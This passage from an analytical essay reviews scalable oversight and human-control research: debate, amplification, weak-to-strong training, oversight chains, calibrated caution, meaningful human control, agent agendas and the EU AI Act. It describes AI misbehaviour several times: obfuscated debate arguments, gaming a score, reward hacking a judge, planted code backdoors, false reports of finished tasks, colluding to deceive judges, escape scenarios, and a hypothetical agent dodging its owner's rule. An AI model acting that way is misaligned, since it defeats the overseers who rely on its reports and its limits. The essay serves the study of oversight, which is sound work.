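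### Arguments that nobody can refute

The debate about primes works because the opponent can tell which half of the count is wrong. In other debates, the opponent may not be able to tell which part is wrong, because a dishonest debater can make an argument so long and complicated that its opponent can't give a short rebuttal. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) credits Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano with identifying this, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem.

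*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates it with factoring. Suppose a debater claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two large primes. A fast test can show that a number has factors without finding them, so both debaters can tell that the claim is false. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors, up to the number's square root, into 100 ranges and claims that none contains a factor. If the number were 8,633, the opponent could quickly find the range containing the factor 89. But if it had a thousand digits, no publicly known method would find a factor in a practical time, so the opponent would have to guess which range to challenge and would be wrong 99 times out of 100.

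One reply is to make each debater write out its whole argument in a form that people can judge. An honest debater can then win without unlimited computing power, but the debate is no longer short. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to making a programmer document every piece of a large program thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

Their own reply changes the opponent's job. In prover–estimator debate, the opponent no longer has to find the flaw:

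1. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator assigns probabilities to them.
3. The prover picks one of the smaller claims and bets that the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that human judgement can settle.

In the factoring example, the estimator can reject the argument as a whole without locating the mistake, by answering that exactly one of the 100 claims is false and that each has a 99% chance of being true. The prover gains only if it can do better than those estimates. If it picks a claim at random and bets that 99% is too low, it wins 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so it gains nothing on average. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an estimator can generally protect itself this way without much more computing power than the prover has.

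This protection limits what an honest prover can argue, because its argument has to be stable, meaning that small errors in the probabilities of its parts must not change the conclusion much. Suppose 40 out of 60 studies find that a drug works. Even if nine of the 40 are wrong, a majority still supports the drug, so the argument is fairly stable. An argument with 100 indispensable steps is unstable, since a 1% doubt about each step could be enough to reject the whole argument. The protocol therefore rejects some correct arguments, because it can't distinguish them from false ones with the same structure. This is another form of legibility tax, and it would most affect long, delicate reasoning that people can't follow unaided.

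In an earlier version, the theorem's definition of stability and the main result were both wrong. Three of the co-authors found and fixed the error, and the corrected version is dated July 2026.

### Splitting a judgement into smaller ones

A debate follows one branch of an argument, while another approach covers all the branches by dividing a hard judgement into pieces a person can manage. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes two early versions of this approach. In factored cognition, a person splits a task into subtasks, each of which they can solve in a reasonable time. Iterated amplification automates this human judgement and builds on it in rounds.

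Suppose an inspector has to decide whether a 600-page safety report supports its conclusion. Amplification would go roughly as follows:

1. She divides the question into ten smaller ones, has AI helpers answer them, and bases her verdict on their answers.
2. Developers train a new model to give the verdicts that she gave with this help.
3. The new model replaces the old helpers, so each of her ten questions can now be about as hard as the one she started with.

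After three rounds, the overseer's verdict could depend on a thousand small judgements, nearly all made by models trained to imitate her. In a related method, recursive reward modelling, people supervise a model using critiques from a second model, which they have supervised in the same way.

Mistakes can build up in such a structure. If a conclusion depends on 100 small judgements and each is 99% reliable, all of them will be right only about 37% of the time, assuming independent errors. Some questions are also hard to divide. One chapter of the report might correctly state that the brakes work on battery power, and another that the battery disconnects in a crash. Both chapters would pass inspection, and someone would notice the danger only by considering them together. The inspector still decides how to divide the question, but to divide it well she may need the understanding she lacks.

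### Learning from a weaker teacher

Weak-to-strong training tries to produce a model that outperforms its overseer, without improving the overseer's own judgement. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) used a small model to stand in for the human overseer. They trained it on correct answers, had it label new examples, and then trained a much stronger model on those imperfect labels. They also trained another copy of the strong model on correct answers to estimate the best it could do.

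Their measure of success is the "performance gap recovered":

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

If the teacher scores 60%, the student 81% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered 21 of the 30 points, or 0.7 of the gap. A student that copied all of its teacher's mistakes would recover none of the gap.

When a model of about GPT-2's ability taught GPT-4, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models on language tasks, and nearly 80% when the training encouraged it to be confident in its own answers. Burns and colleagues explain that the stronger model already has most of the relevant ability from its earlier training, so the weaker one only has to bring it out. But the method worked poorly for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to the human feedback that developers rely on.

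Later results have been mixed. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) found that with image classifiers, the share of the gap recovered fell steadily as the gap widened. In 2026, two Anthropic researchers spent a week on the problem with small open models and recovered 23% of the gap. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* reports that a team of Claude agents then raised this to 97% in five days, for about $18,000. Anthropic also found that the agents gamed the score in ways it had not anticipated, and according to The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task*, the gains disappeared in production.

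Nobody can calculate the measure's ceiling without knowing the correct answers. For a task whose results nobody can judge, developers would therefore have to assume that a method that worked on other tasks also works on this one.

I think human control also faces a deeper problem, because the student improves on its teacher by departing from the teacher's labels. This helps when a label is a mistake, but a label can also express an unusual preference. Suppose an editor rejects advertisements that are accurate but manipulative, while most of the text the student learned from treats them as acceptable. If the student treats the editor's rejections as errors, it will accept the advertisements. Its results would then depend less on what the editor wants, even if it scored higher on questions of fact.

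### What recent trials found

Early experiments on debate often gave the debaters a text that the judge couldn't read. Debate helped the judge in some of these experiments, but perhaps only because the debaters quoted the text. More recent trials come closer to testing a difference in ability between the debaters and the judge.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on scientific and technical topics that few of them knew well, such as mirror life. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of them to start with a false belief about the topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. When a single AI argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, which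 is no real change. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), debate improved people's accuracy on claims about COVID-19 by 6.9%, while a single adviser lowered it by 1.3%.

Debate therefore seems to help people whose first impression is wrong. But the judges in the newer study ended up only a little better than the 50% they would get by guessing between two statements. Combining several people's verdicts by weighted voting did better, raising accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Even that accuracy would be far too low for approving the work of a system that is right 99% of the time.

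Results for AI judges varied by model. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the drop could be due to chance. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) offer an explanation for such differences. They tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles, with a critic free to agree or disagree with the proposed answer. In three pairs, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, mostly by stopping it from accepting wrong answers. In all three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections.

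In the two pairs that didn't benefit, the critic and judge were about equally good, and the judge checked much less when it had a critic. It summarised the critic's opinion as if it were evidence. People who monitor reliable machines make a similar mistake. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the finding suggests that adding a critic can reduce checking. Further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference.

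Debate may be more useful for training a model than for judging its finished answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using a weaker model as the judge. Without a critic, the model learned to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. Accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without a critic and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between those two.

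The lasting stability matters more than the two extra points because developers who don't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, and so can't stop training then. However, the critic learned to exploit the judge. In preliminary runs it won almost every debate by writing longer critiques, until Kenton and colleagues imposed a limit of up to 150 words. They think debate training will probably lead to players deceiving the judge unless developers restrict them, and they acknowledge that a word limit can also stop a critic from explaining a real flaw clearly.

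### Chains of overseers

All of these trials involve fairly small differences in ability. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to estimate what happens as the difference grows. They used Elo ratings, which chess players use to compare strength. A player rated 400 points above an opponent has odds of 10 to 1 in their favour.

Each model received a general rating, based on people's votes for the better of two chatbots' answers, and two ratings for each of four games, one for its skill as the overseer and one for its skill at defeating oversight. Engels and colleagues plotted how each skill rose with general ability. The table gives their estimates of how often oversight would succeed if the overseen system's general rating were 400 points higher than the overseer's.

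| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Find the player who is secretly eliminating the others | 13.5% |
| Debate | Choose the debater with the right answer | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a fault that another model has hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a simulated crisis | 9.4% |

Debate's estimate of 51.7% is by far the highest, but it is close to no oversight at all, because the overseer chooses between two answers and would be right half the time by guessing. The estimates already assume the most effective chain of overseers. In such a chain, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next, and every step has to succeed.

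A chain of overseers helps only if the game favours the overseer by enough when both sides are equally able. Suppose skill on both sides rises point for point with general ability. If the game favours neither side, Engels and colleagues' formula implies that a single step across a 400-point gap succeeds 9% of the time. Each of two 200-point steps succeeds 24% of the time, so both succeed only 6% of the time. If the game gives overseers a 400-point advantage, a single step succeeds 50% of the time, but each of the two smaller steps succeeds 76% of the time, and both succeed 58% of the time.

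Engels and colleagues infer that designers should look for tasks that favour the overseer and on which greater intelligence helps the overseer more than the system it oversees. In debate, models with greater general ability were better judges, but they were no better at misleading judges when they acted as debaters. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the attackers more than the overseers, mainly because stronger models more often produced hidden faults that worked, not because they hid them better.

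These figures are rough. The researchers told models to act as adversaries, which is different from a model having learned to deceive. The models also date from early 2025 or before. The calculation treats the steps as independent, but a flawed model that passes one step becomes the overseer at the next. I put more weight on the comparison between games than on any of the percentages. The repeated risk is serious even if each chain is quite reliable. If every new generation of models needs a new chain, each chain has a 10% chance of failing, and failure is permanent, then the chance of having kept control falls below one half by the seventh generation.

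### Caution that adjusts itself

Overseers might also work together while a system is in use, without understanding it well enough to say what it should do. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, designed a method for this:

1. The system proposes several actions and scores their usefulness. One of them is always a cautious option, such as doing nothing.
2. A group of weaker overseers, usually other AI models, scores every action.
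3. Each action receives a penalty equal to the total difference between the overseers' scores for it and their scores for the cautious option.
4. The program multiplies the penalty by a caution level, λ, subtracts the result from the action's usefulness, and picks the action with the highest total.
5. If the chosen action turns out to be harmful, λ goes up. If not, it goes down slightly.

Suppose an action has a usefulness of 0.9 and a penalty of 0.5, while the cautious option has a usefulness of 0.3. When λ is 1, the action scores 0.4, so the program takes it. When λ is 1.5, the action scores 0.15, so the program chooses the cautious option.

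People set the rate of harm they will tolerate. With a target of 5% and the step size from one of the experiments, a harmful action raises λ by 0.285 and a harmless one lowers it by 0.015. It takes 19 harmless actions to cancel out a harmful one, which holds the long-run rate to about one in 20. Overman and Bayati prove that the rate will settle at or below the target whatever situations arise, as long as the cautious option is always harmless and the overseers always score other actions differently from it. The guarantee holds even if the overseers are bad at spotting danger, but the program then falls back on the cautious option more often.

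In the main test, a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent wrote three fixes for each of 300 software problems. The experimenters told it to hide a security flaw in about half of the most thorough fixes. Ten instances of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then reviewed the fixes, each seeing only four other files from the project. With a 5% target, the program chose a flawed fix 5.0% of the time and solved 14.3% of the problems. Always choosing the cautious option, a minimal fix, solved 12.0% with no planted flaws. Always choosing the most thorough fix solved 29.0%, but 55.0% of those choices contained a flaw.

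The method provided the promised safety, but the overseers contributed little to the result. Choosing the thorough fix for a random 9% of the problems and the minimal fix for the rest would also have produced a flaw rate of about 5% and solved about 13.5% of the problems. However, random selection would require knowing the 55% figure in advance, whereas the program found the right level of caution as it ran.

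The overseers did better in a text adventure game with ethical choices. With a 15% target, violations fell from 21.5% to 12.7%, and the agent earned about the same reward as without oversight. A random mixture with that rate of violations would have lost about 15% of the reward.

Somebody still has to find out whether each action did harm. Overman and Bayati show that the guarantee holds despite some delay and error in this feedback, but it can't work for a treatment whose effects take forty years to appear. They also warn that controlling an average rate is not well suited to very rare catastrophes.

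### Are laboratories using these methods?

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield stated in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (October 2026) that no frontier laboratory had been documented using scalable oversight protocols in production. They proposed that auditors instead test whether staff understand the work they direct.

The statement fits the published evidence on the more formal methods. Kenton and colleagues work at Google DeepMind, but they trained an experimental model on problems with known answers, and Anthropic's weak-to-strong gains apparently did not carry over to production. However, laboratories don't publish everything about how they train models, so the lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried.

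The statement is harder to defend if "scalable oversight" includes any use of AI to help people check AI. OpenAI announced in 2024 that it was starting to use a model trained to write critiques to help the people who rate its models' answers. Bodkin and colleagues themselves describe a stage of AI adoption where automatic reviews check AI-written code and people step in only for exceptions. The creator of Anthropic's coding tool says the company has reached this stage. Bodkin and colleagues also quote an OpenAI researcher who sees no choice but to have one copy of the company's Astra model read another's output. Laboratories have therefore adopted machine help but, as far as anyone has documented, not the adversarial rules meant to make it trustworthy.

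Bodkin and colleagues seem to be motivated as much by the volume of AI output as by its difficulty. They expect the volume to overwhelm human reviewers long before the output becomes too difficult for experts to understand. This is the same problem of scarce attention that concerned Amodei and colleagues in 2016.

### Control that comes from automation

If these methods work, adding automation gives people more control. A judge with a good AI critic can reject wrong answers that she would otherwise have approved. This counts against the old single scale, on which more automation meant less human control. But control and automation still aren't independent, because the judge's effective control depends on the quality of her critic. If the critic gets worse or becomes unavailable, she still has the formal authority to reject answers but loses much of her ability to tell which ones are wrong.

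The link between human control and automation could become more favourable as AI improves. Elasky and colleagues cite earlier research that found larger models are better critics but also produce work that is harder to criticise. The overseer gains if criticism improves faster than the work becomes harder to criticise, but nobody has shown that this will happen across the tasks that matter.

The overseer also has to decide whether to trust the critic. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the critic helped only when it was a better judge than the one it was assisting, so an overseer whom a critic can help can't assess it just by comparing its verdicts with her own. Debate is meant to reduce the need for trust by rewarding each system for exposing the other's mistakes. This protection is weaker if both debaters are copies of one model, as they were in Carro and colleagues' experiments, because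 a flaw that neither can detect will never come up. Engels and colleagues add that advanced systems might cooperate to deceive the judge instead of competing.

Overseers can test a critic on work whose faults they already know. A laboratory might plant 100 faults in a system's code and count how many the critic reports. If it reports 95, the laboratory has good reason to rely on it for faults of that kind. But people can only plant faults they understand, and they most need the critic to find faults they don't understand.

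## Setting goals and limits in advance

People who can't judge a system's individual results might still control it by deciding, before it starts, what it should achieve and what it must not do. A taxi passenger does this by naming a destination and leaving the route to the driver. Philosophers and lawyers have studied this form of control most closely under the name "meaningful human control", a standard that came from a debate about weapons.

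### A standard for weapons

In 2013 the campaign group Article 36 called on the British government to protect "meaningful human control over individual attacks" as weapons became able to choose their own targets. According to *Human-controllable AI*, the phrase was central to United Nations talks on such weapons by 2014. Its supporters wanted people to do more than take part in the process. A soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on takes part in every attack but has no information that would justify refusing one.

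The phrase spread before people agreed on what it meant. Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, reports that a UN expert group now uses "context-appropriate human judgment and control", probably because some states found the older term too political.

Much of the later philosophical work starts from a definition by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They adapted a theory of moral responsibility by John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who hold that people control their actions when the process behind those actions responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with agoraphobia may see a good reason to run into the street and help a stranger, yet be unable to do it. The phobia governs her behaviour without responding to the reason. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process by which people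 act, and set two conditions for controlling it:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant human reasons, so it would behave differently if those reasons, or the facts that bear on them, were different.
- **Tracing:** at least one person who designs or uses the system has an adequate technical and moral understanding of it, including their own responsibility for what it does.

Tracking resembles Dennett's account of control, since both concern what would happen if people wanted something else. Tracking also covers how a system responds to the facts that matter to them. If a commander wants to spare children, a weapon under her control must hold its fire whenever children are near the target, however rarely that happens. A good record doesn't prove that the weapon would hold its fire in those cases. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from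 huskies without a mistake by detecting snow in the background, so it would have mistaken a husky in the snow for a wolf.

Neither condition requires anyone to act while the system is running. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that high autonomy can and should go together with human control, which is close to Shneiderman's claim. In their account, the relevant reasons can be those of designers or legislators as well as users. They also accept that a system could meet both conditions and still serve bad ends.

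### Better tracking, harder tracing

Better performance can improve tracking. A driver who wants to avoid hurting anyone may still miss a cyclist at dusk, while a car with better sensors would brake. The car then responds to the driver's own reason more reliably than the driver does. Similarly, if someone asks a capable language model to clear their afternoon, it may keep a hospital appointment they don't want to lose, while a simpler program would delete everything.

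But a system can also do a task very well without responding to the reasons people had for giving it the task. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore require that people be able to demonstrate that it responds to those reasons. An overseer could do this without knowing how the system works, by changing a reason and seeing whether the system's behaviour changes. A hospital might tell its scheduling system that patients who travel a long way should no longer get early appointments, then check next week's list. Such tests have the same weakness as planting faults to test a critic, because people can only vary the reasons they have thought of. People also have to recognise the right response, which they can't do when nobody can judge the results.

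There is also some dispute about which reasons count. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argues that a system must track normative reasons, which are considerations that actually count for or against an action, whether or not they motivate the user. A machine with better moral judgement than its user could then satisfy the condition by doing what she ought to want. The results might be good for everyone, but they would not depend on what she does want, so she would not have control in the sense that matters for Shneiderman's claim.

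Superhuman performance is a bigger problem for tracing, because somebody has to understand the system well enough to answer for it. Tracing comes from cases like drunk driving, where the driver can't control the car by the time he crashes but is responsible because he chose to drink. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend it to a pilot whose aircraft has an automatic collision-avoidance system. Before he flies, he should check that the system will let him do what he ought to do. He can't check everything, so he relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if one of them was careless, that person may be responsible.

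Tracing therefore can't require one person to understand everything, or nobody would count as controlling an airliner. But *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) explains that knowledge and responsibility can't belong to entirely different parties either. A manufacturer might know how badly drivers supervise a partly automated car, yet pass all responsibility to them in its terms and conditions. The drivers accept the responsibility but overestimate the car. Neither party then has both the knowledge and the responsibility that tracing requires.

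Understanding also comes in degrees. In *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science*, Ratti (2026) applies both conditions to research and says that control grows as a system meets them more fully. Psychiatrists can choose which features of a brain scan a model uses, such as the thickness of the cortex, and then explain its output in terms their field accepts. When the model constructs its own features, tracing becomes weaker even if the predictions improve, because it is much harder to say what those features are or whether psychiatry gives any reason to use them.

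An overseer most needs to know what a system might do and when it would fail. She doesn't need to follow how it chooses its actions. The owner of a chess program can't understand how it picks its moves, but she knows they will all be legal, so she can safely answer for it. An agent with access to her email, her bank account and the web might be less skilled at its job than the chess program is at chess, but nobody could list everything it might do. A wide range of possible actions therefore damages tracing more than skill does. In practice, more skilful agents also tend to have a wider range, because they find more uses for the same tools.

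### What the driver wanted

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio sort reasons by how closely they bear on a single action. A "proximal" reason is simple and immediate, such as the intention to brake now. A "distal" reason is broader and more distant, such as the plan to get home safely, and laws and social norms are more distant still. They warn that if a car counts as under control whenever it follows someone's general plan, people may be holding "very loose reins".

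Their main example is a 2016 crash in which a Tesla Model S in "autopilot" mode hit a lorry crossing the road, killing the Tesla's driver. The car's sensors had failed to recognise the lorry. Tesla required drivers to stay alert, and said in its defence that this driver had ignored several warnings to take the wheel.

If we consider only the driver's immediate reasons, the car was under his control, since it would have stopped if he had braked in time. But he also wanted to arrive safely, and the car detected neither the lorry nor the fact that he was in no position to step in. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest that a car able to detect that the driver couldn't step in could have slowed down and stopped in the emergency lane. More automation would then have served his goal of arriving safely better than the working brake pedal did.

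They also think people can gain control over traffic while doing less of the driving, if cars respond to the plans of road designers, lawmakers and society as well as the driver's. This supports compatibility, but partly because it counts other people's control as well as the driver's. A law that made every car obey the speed limit would give lawmakers more control over traffic but take some away from a driver rushing to hospital.

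### Delegating without losing control

People often introduce new technology to improve their control over a task, then fear that the machine is taking control away from them. *The Control Paradox* (Di Nucci, 2020) is named after this pattern. The fear can be mistaken, because giving up control over the steps of a task may increase control over its result. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20°C is more likely to get the temperature they want than someone who tends a fire all day and decides when to add each log.

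Wood takes delegation much further, arguing that people can control a weapon even if nobody can guide it or call it back after launch, as long as they limit beforehand what it can do. Some limits are physical. A weapon that carries a single grenade can't bring down a tall building, and one with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away. Other limits concern time and place. An anti-tank weapon that relies on radar, sound and ground vibrations may mistake a bulldozer for a tank, so a commander can keep it away from building sites, or use it near farmland only at night. She can also require several sensors to agree before it fires.

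Wood borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon applies them. He thinks control depends on the policy loop. He points out that requiring a person to control each attack directly would also rule out anti-missile defences that have been in service for decades.

Wood calls a machine "will-extending" if a person decides what she wants and uses the machine to achieve it, and "will-offloading" if she lets the machine decide for her. His example of offloading is software that recommends targets for a person to approve. She has the final say over every strike, but may defer to the software so completely that she decides nothing. On his account, a weapon that people can no longer intervene in can therefore be under more human control than software whose recommendations a person has to approve.

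This fits the evidence that people struggle to improve on a machine that outperforms them. But the distinction depends more on how people use a machine than on the machine itself. A commander who accepts whatever limits software suggests for her weapon has offloaded her will at an earlier stage.

Wood also thinks the tracking condition demands too much. He imagines a smart thermostat that learns to keep its owner comfortable, and turns the heating down because the owner is wearing a thick sweater. A colleague with a medical condition is visiting that day, and the cold could make him ill. The thermostat doesn't respond to this reason, but Wood says the owner still controls it and has forgotten to account for his guest.

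He is right about thermostats, because a thermostat changes only the temperature and its owner can easily foresee how a cold room will affect a guest. A system that can do more will meet more situations for which its user has set no rule. More then depends on whether the system responds to reasons the user never stated, as tracking requires.

Wood's argument depends on users being able to reasonably foresee a system's effects, so he excludes systems that keep learning in the field. He answers more general worries about unpredictability with the example of a grenade, which a soldier controls without knowing where each fragment will land. But the fragments scatter within a known distance. When a system finds options that nobody considered, its results can fall outside the range people prepared for. By Wood's test, people would control such a system only to the extent that they had confined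 it, for example by limiting its fuel or its access to other machines.

### Written instructions for an agent

Offices have a similar problem with AI agents. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) describes the head of a research group who puts an agent in charge of her professional correspondence. It sorts messages, drafts routine replies, arranges meetings and turns down unimportant requests, handling dozens of items an hour. If it handles 40 and she spends a minute checking each, she will spend 40 minutes of every hour checking and might as well answer the messages herself.

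Even then she could miss the most serious problems. Each time the agent declines a meeting, it has a good reason, such as a full calendar or a minor topic. But students tend to ask at short notice, so most of the refusals go to them, and she cares a great deal about supervising students. If students sent 20% of the requests and received 60% of the refusals, she couldn't tell by looking at any single refusal.

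The agent also has a good reason each time it forwards an unpublished manuscript to a researcher who has asked about it, but after half a dozen requests the confidential draft is circulating widely. Each step satisfies her immediate reasons, but the overall result fails her distant ones. She might notice both patterns if she reviewed the whole week's record, but by then the students would have missed their meetings and other people would have the draft.

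Baum and colleagues therefore propose "anticipatory oversight". Before the agent starts, she writes a "normative agenda" with four kinds of content:

- the purposes of the work, and which take priority when they conflict;
- boundaries on the actions, tools, data and contacts the agent may use;
- considerations to guide it where the rules run out, such as her commitment to her students;
- triggers for handing a decision back to her, such as high stakes, an unfamiliar situation or signs of a worrying pattern.

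A human assistant would learn much of this by working in a university, and she could ask him whether he saw why it mattered. She can't rely on either with an agent, so she has to put more of it in writing. Baum and colleagues don't expect her to write a complete agenda. She may discover some of her own priorities only when she sees the agent neglect them, so she periodically compares its record with the agenda, revises the agenda and starts again. She also still intervenes during the work when a trigger occurs, but she has chosen those situations beforehand.

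Baum and colleagues say the agent should track the reasons she has in her roles as a supervisor, a colleague and a member of her university, not whatever would be best from everyone's point of view.

They distinguish four ways in which the arrangement can fail:

| Failure | What goes wrong | Who has to answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The agenda omits something that her role required, such as the priority of students | The head of the group |
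| Translation | The system can't take up the agenda properly, for instance because it turns a reason with exceptions into a rigid rule | The provider of the system |
| Compliance | The agent departs from the agenda while it works | The provider |
| Inspection | Nobody reads the record against the agenda | The head of the group if she was careless, the provider if the record was unreadable |

Baum and colleagues hold that she may have to explain and justify harm even if her agenda was reasonable and she inspected the record carefully, because she had an earlier opportunity to take precautions. They distinguish this from deserving blame. Their account makes clear who owes the students an explanation. But she can be responsible in this sense without having control, since she could explain every failure without having been able to prevent any of them.

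Baum and colleagues also consider the objection that agendas and inspection records create an illusion of control. An organisation could produce both to satisfy a regulator while its agents carried on as before. They reply that their framework makes this identifiable, though it doesn't prevent it. A genuine agenda contains reasons as well as rules, and a genuine inspection looks for patterns across many actions. This defence is modest, because an outsider would have to study the agenda and the record closely to tell the difference. A quicker test would be to change the agenda and see whether the agent's behaviour changed, or to count how often an inspection had led to a revision.

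Baum and colleagues cite a test in which some deployed agents reported that they had finished a task when they had not. Such false reports especially undermine inspection if the overseer relies on an agent's own account of its work. Baum and colleagues conclude that if high-risk uses need anticipatory oversight and today's systems can't support it, people should postpone those uses. That would preserve control by giving up automation, at least temporarily, which is hard to reconcile with non-interference.

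### Who decides when the agent knows better?

Gholinejad (2026), in *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, offers a simple model of how human review falls behind as a coding agent speeds up. Suppose an agent makes *r* changes a day to a program, and each change relies on *k* pieces of knowledge about the project. Each piece is out of date with probability *s*. Engineers can review *c* changes a day, and a review catches a change based on outdated knowledge with probability *d*. Once *r* is at least as large as *c*, the number of such changes that escape review each day is

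[1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ](*r* − *cd*).

If *k* is 5 and *s* is 5%, about 23% of changes rely on something outdated. Suppose engineers can review 100 changes a day and catch 80% of the outdated ones among those. They will miss about 5 a day when the agent makes 100 changes and about 208 when it makes 1,000, a 46-fold increase in misses for a tenfold increase in output. Some of the missed changes will be harmless, since outdated knowledge can still be right about the point that matters.

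Gholinejad proposes that people approve records of the project's main decisions and the rules for how its parts interact, instead of trying to read every change. Automatic checks then compare each change with those records. A more capable agent can't replace the records, because it can't infer decisions that left no trace in the code.

He also argues, as his opinion, that greater capability need not bring greater authority. An agent might predict the consequences of a decision better than any engineer and still not be entitled to make it, because the decision trades off costs, risks and obligations that the project's owners must answer for. He thinks the boundary of human authority should stay where it is as agents improve, while exercising that authority takes less effort.

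This is persuasive as a claim about formal authority, because knowing exactly what two options will lead to doesn't settle which is preferable. Effective control is harder to keep, because owners who learn about the options only from the agent will tend to choose whichever one it describes more favourably. They would need some independent way to check the description, or at least a second agent with a reason to dispute it.

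Gholinejad reports no measured benefit from his method, but he found evidence that written guidance goes out of date. He examined 452 of the most popular public projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and found instruction files for agents in about 49% of them. In the median file that named locations within the project, between 9.5% and 22% of those locations did not exist, depending on how he counted. His method also depends on decision records, but his own project contained none. If agents are controlled through written limits, people will probably fail to write some of them down or keep them up to date.

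### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act turns some of these ideas into legal duties. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, such as those for the administration of justice or access to education. It requires providers to design them so that the people who oversee them can:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations, and watch for anomalies and unexpected performance;
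- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or bring it safely to a halt.

These measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. Article 26 also requires organisations using such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills.

These duties are not yet in force. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) reports that the EU has postponed its high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. It adds that an AI agent doesn't necessarily count as high-risk, so the rules might never apply to one that only manages correspondence.

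Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act's approach to oversight is a poor fit for systems meant to run largely on their own. Baum and colleagues are more hopeful and argue that an agenda and regular inspections are compatible with Article 14. The duty to let overseers understand a system's relevant capacities is close to the tracing condition and has the same difficulty. If a system can find options that nobody has considered, people may not learn which of its capacities were relevant until the system has used them.

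### Keeping every limit and missing the point

Suppose the head of the research group reads the first week's record and notices how many students the agent has turned away. She adds a rule that it must never decline a student's request for a meeting. It must also answer every message within a day and keep her mornings free for writing. The following week, the agent offers students only times when their published timetables show a lecture, and most of them give up. It has stayed within every written limit, and its record shows no refusals.

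The agent satisfied her immediate reasons but not her distant one, so tracking has failed. Tracing is at best partial. She knows what the agent can do with a calendar and might have guessed that it would get around her rule, but she could not have said how. Wood might reply that she used it carelessly, as he says of someone who fires a gun blindly into the air, but anyone can foresee that bullets will come down. It is unclear how his standard of reasonable foresight applies when a person can expect a surprise without knowing what it will be.

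For Baum and colleagues, who is responsible depends on what else she wrote in the agenda. If it contained only the rule, the specification was at fault and she is responsible. If it also said that she wanted to spend time supervising students, the agent failed to comply and the provider is responsible. The students are equally badly off in both cases, but stating the purpose gives her, and any automatic check, a standard for judging the agent's solution wrong.

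Gholinejad gives a constructed example in which a written reason does prevent the harm. A software project decides not to store prices on customers' devices and records why. Months later, an agent that has to make the program faster stores them there, and its change passes every test. A check against the old decision finds the conflict, and the owners can then reject the change or revise the decision. This works only because somebody had already considered the idea, since otherwise there would be no record for the change to contradict.

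The powers listed in Article 14 would let the head of the group reverse the agent's offers or switch it off, but she first has to notice that something is wrong. She would do better to count the meetings that students attend, because that measures her purpose more directly than her rule does. Counting refusals won't help, because there are none. If the number of attended meetings falls from eight a week to one, she has good reason to investigate, even if she has no idea how the agent caused it.

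She could also forbid the agent to use any method she has not approved, but this would rule out useful new methods as well as the trick with the timetables. For example, the agent might notice that six students have asked about the same statistical test and arrange one session for all of them. Much of the value of a very capable agent lies in finding solutions that its user would not have found.

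One compromise is to have the agent ask its supervisor before it tries anything new. At 40 items an hour, the agent handles 320 in an eight-hour day. If 2% of them involve something new, the supervisor gets about six questions. If a more capable agent has a new idea for half of them, she gets 160 and is back to reviewing its work step by step. The same rule therefore takes more of her time as the agent improves, so in this case automation makes control more work.

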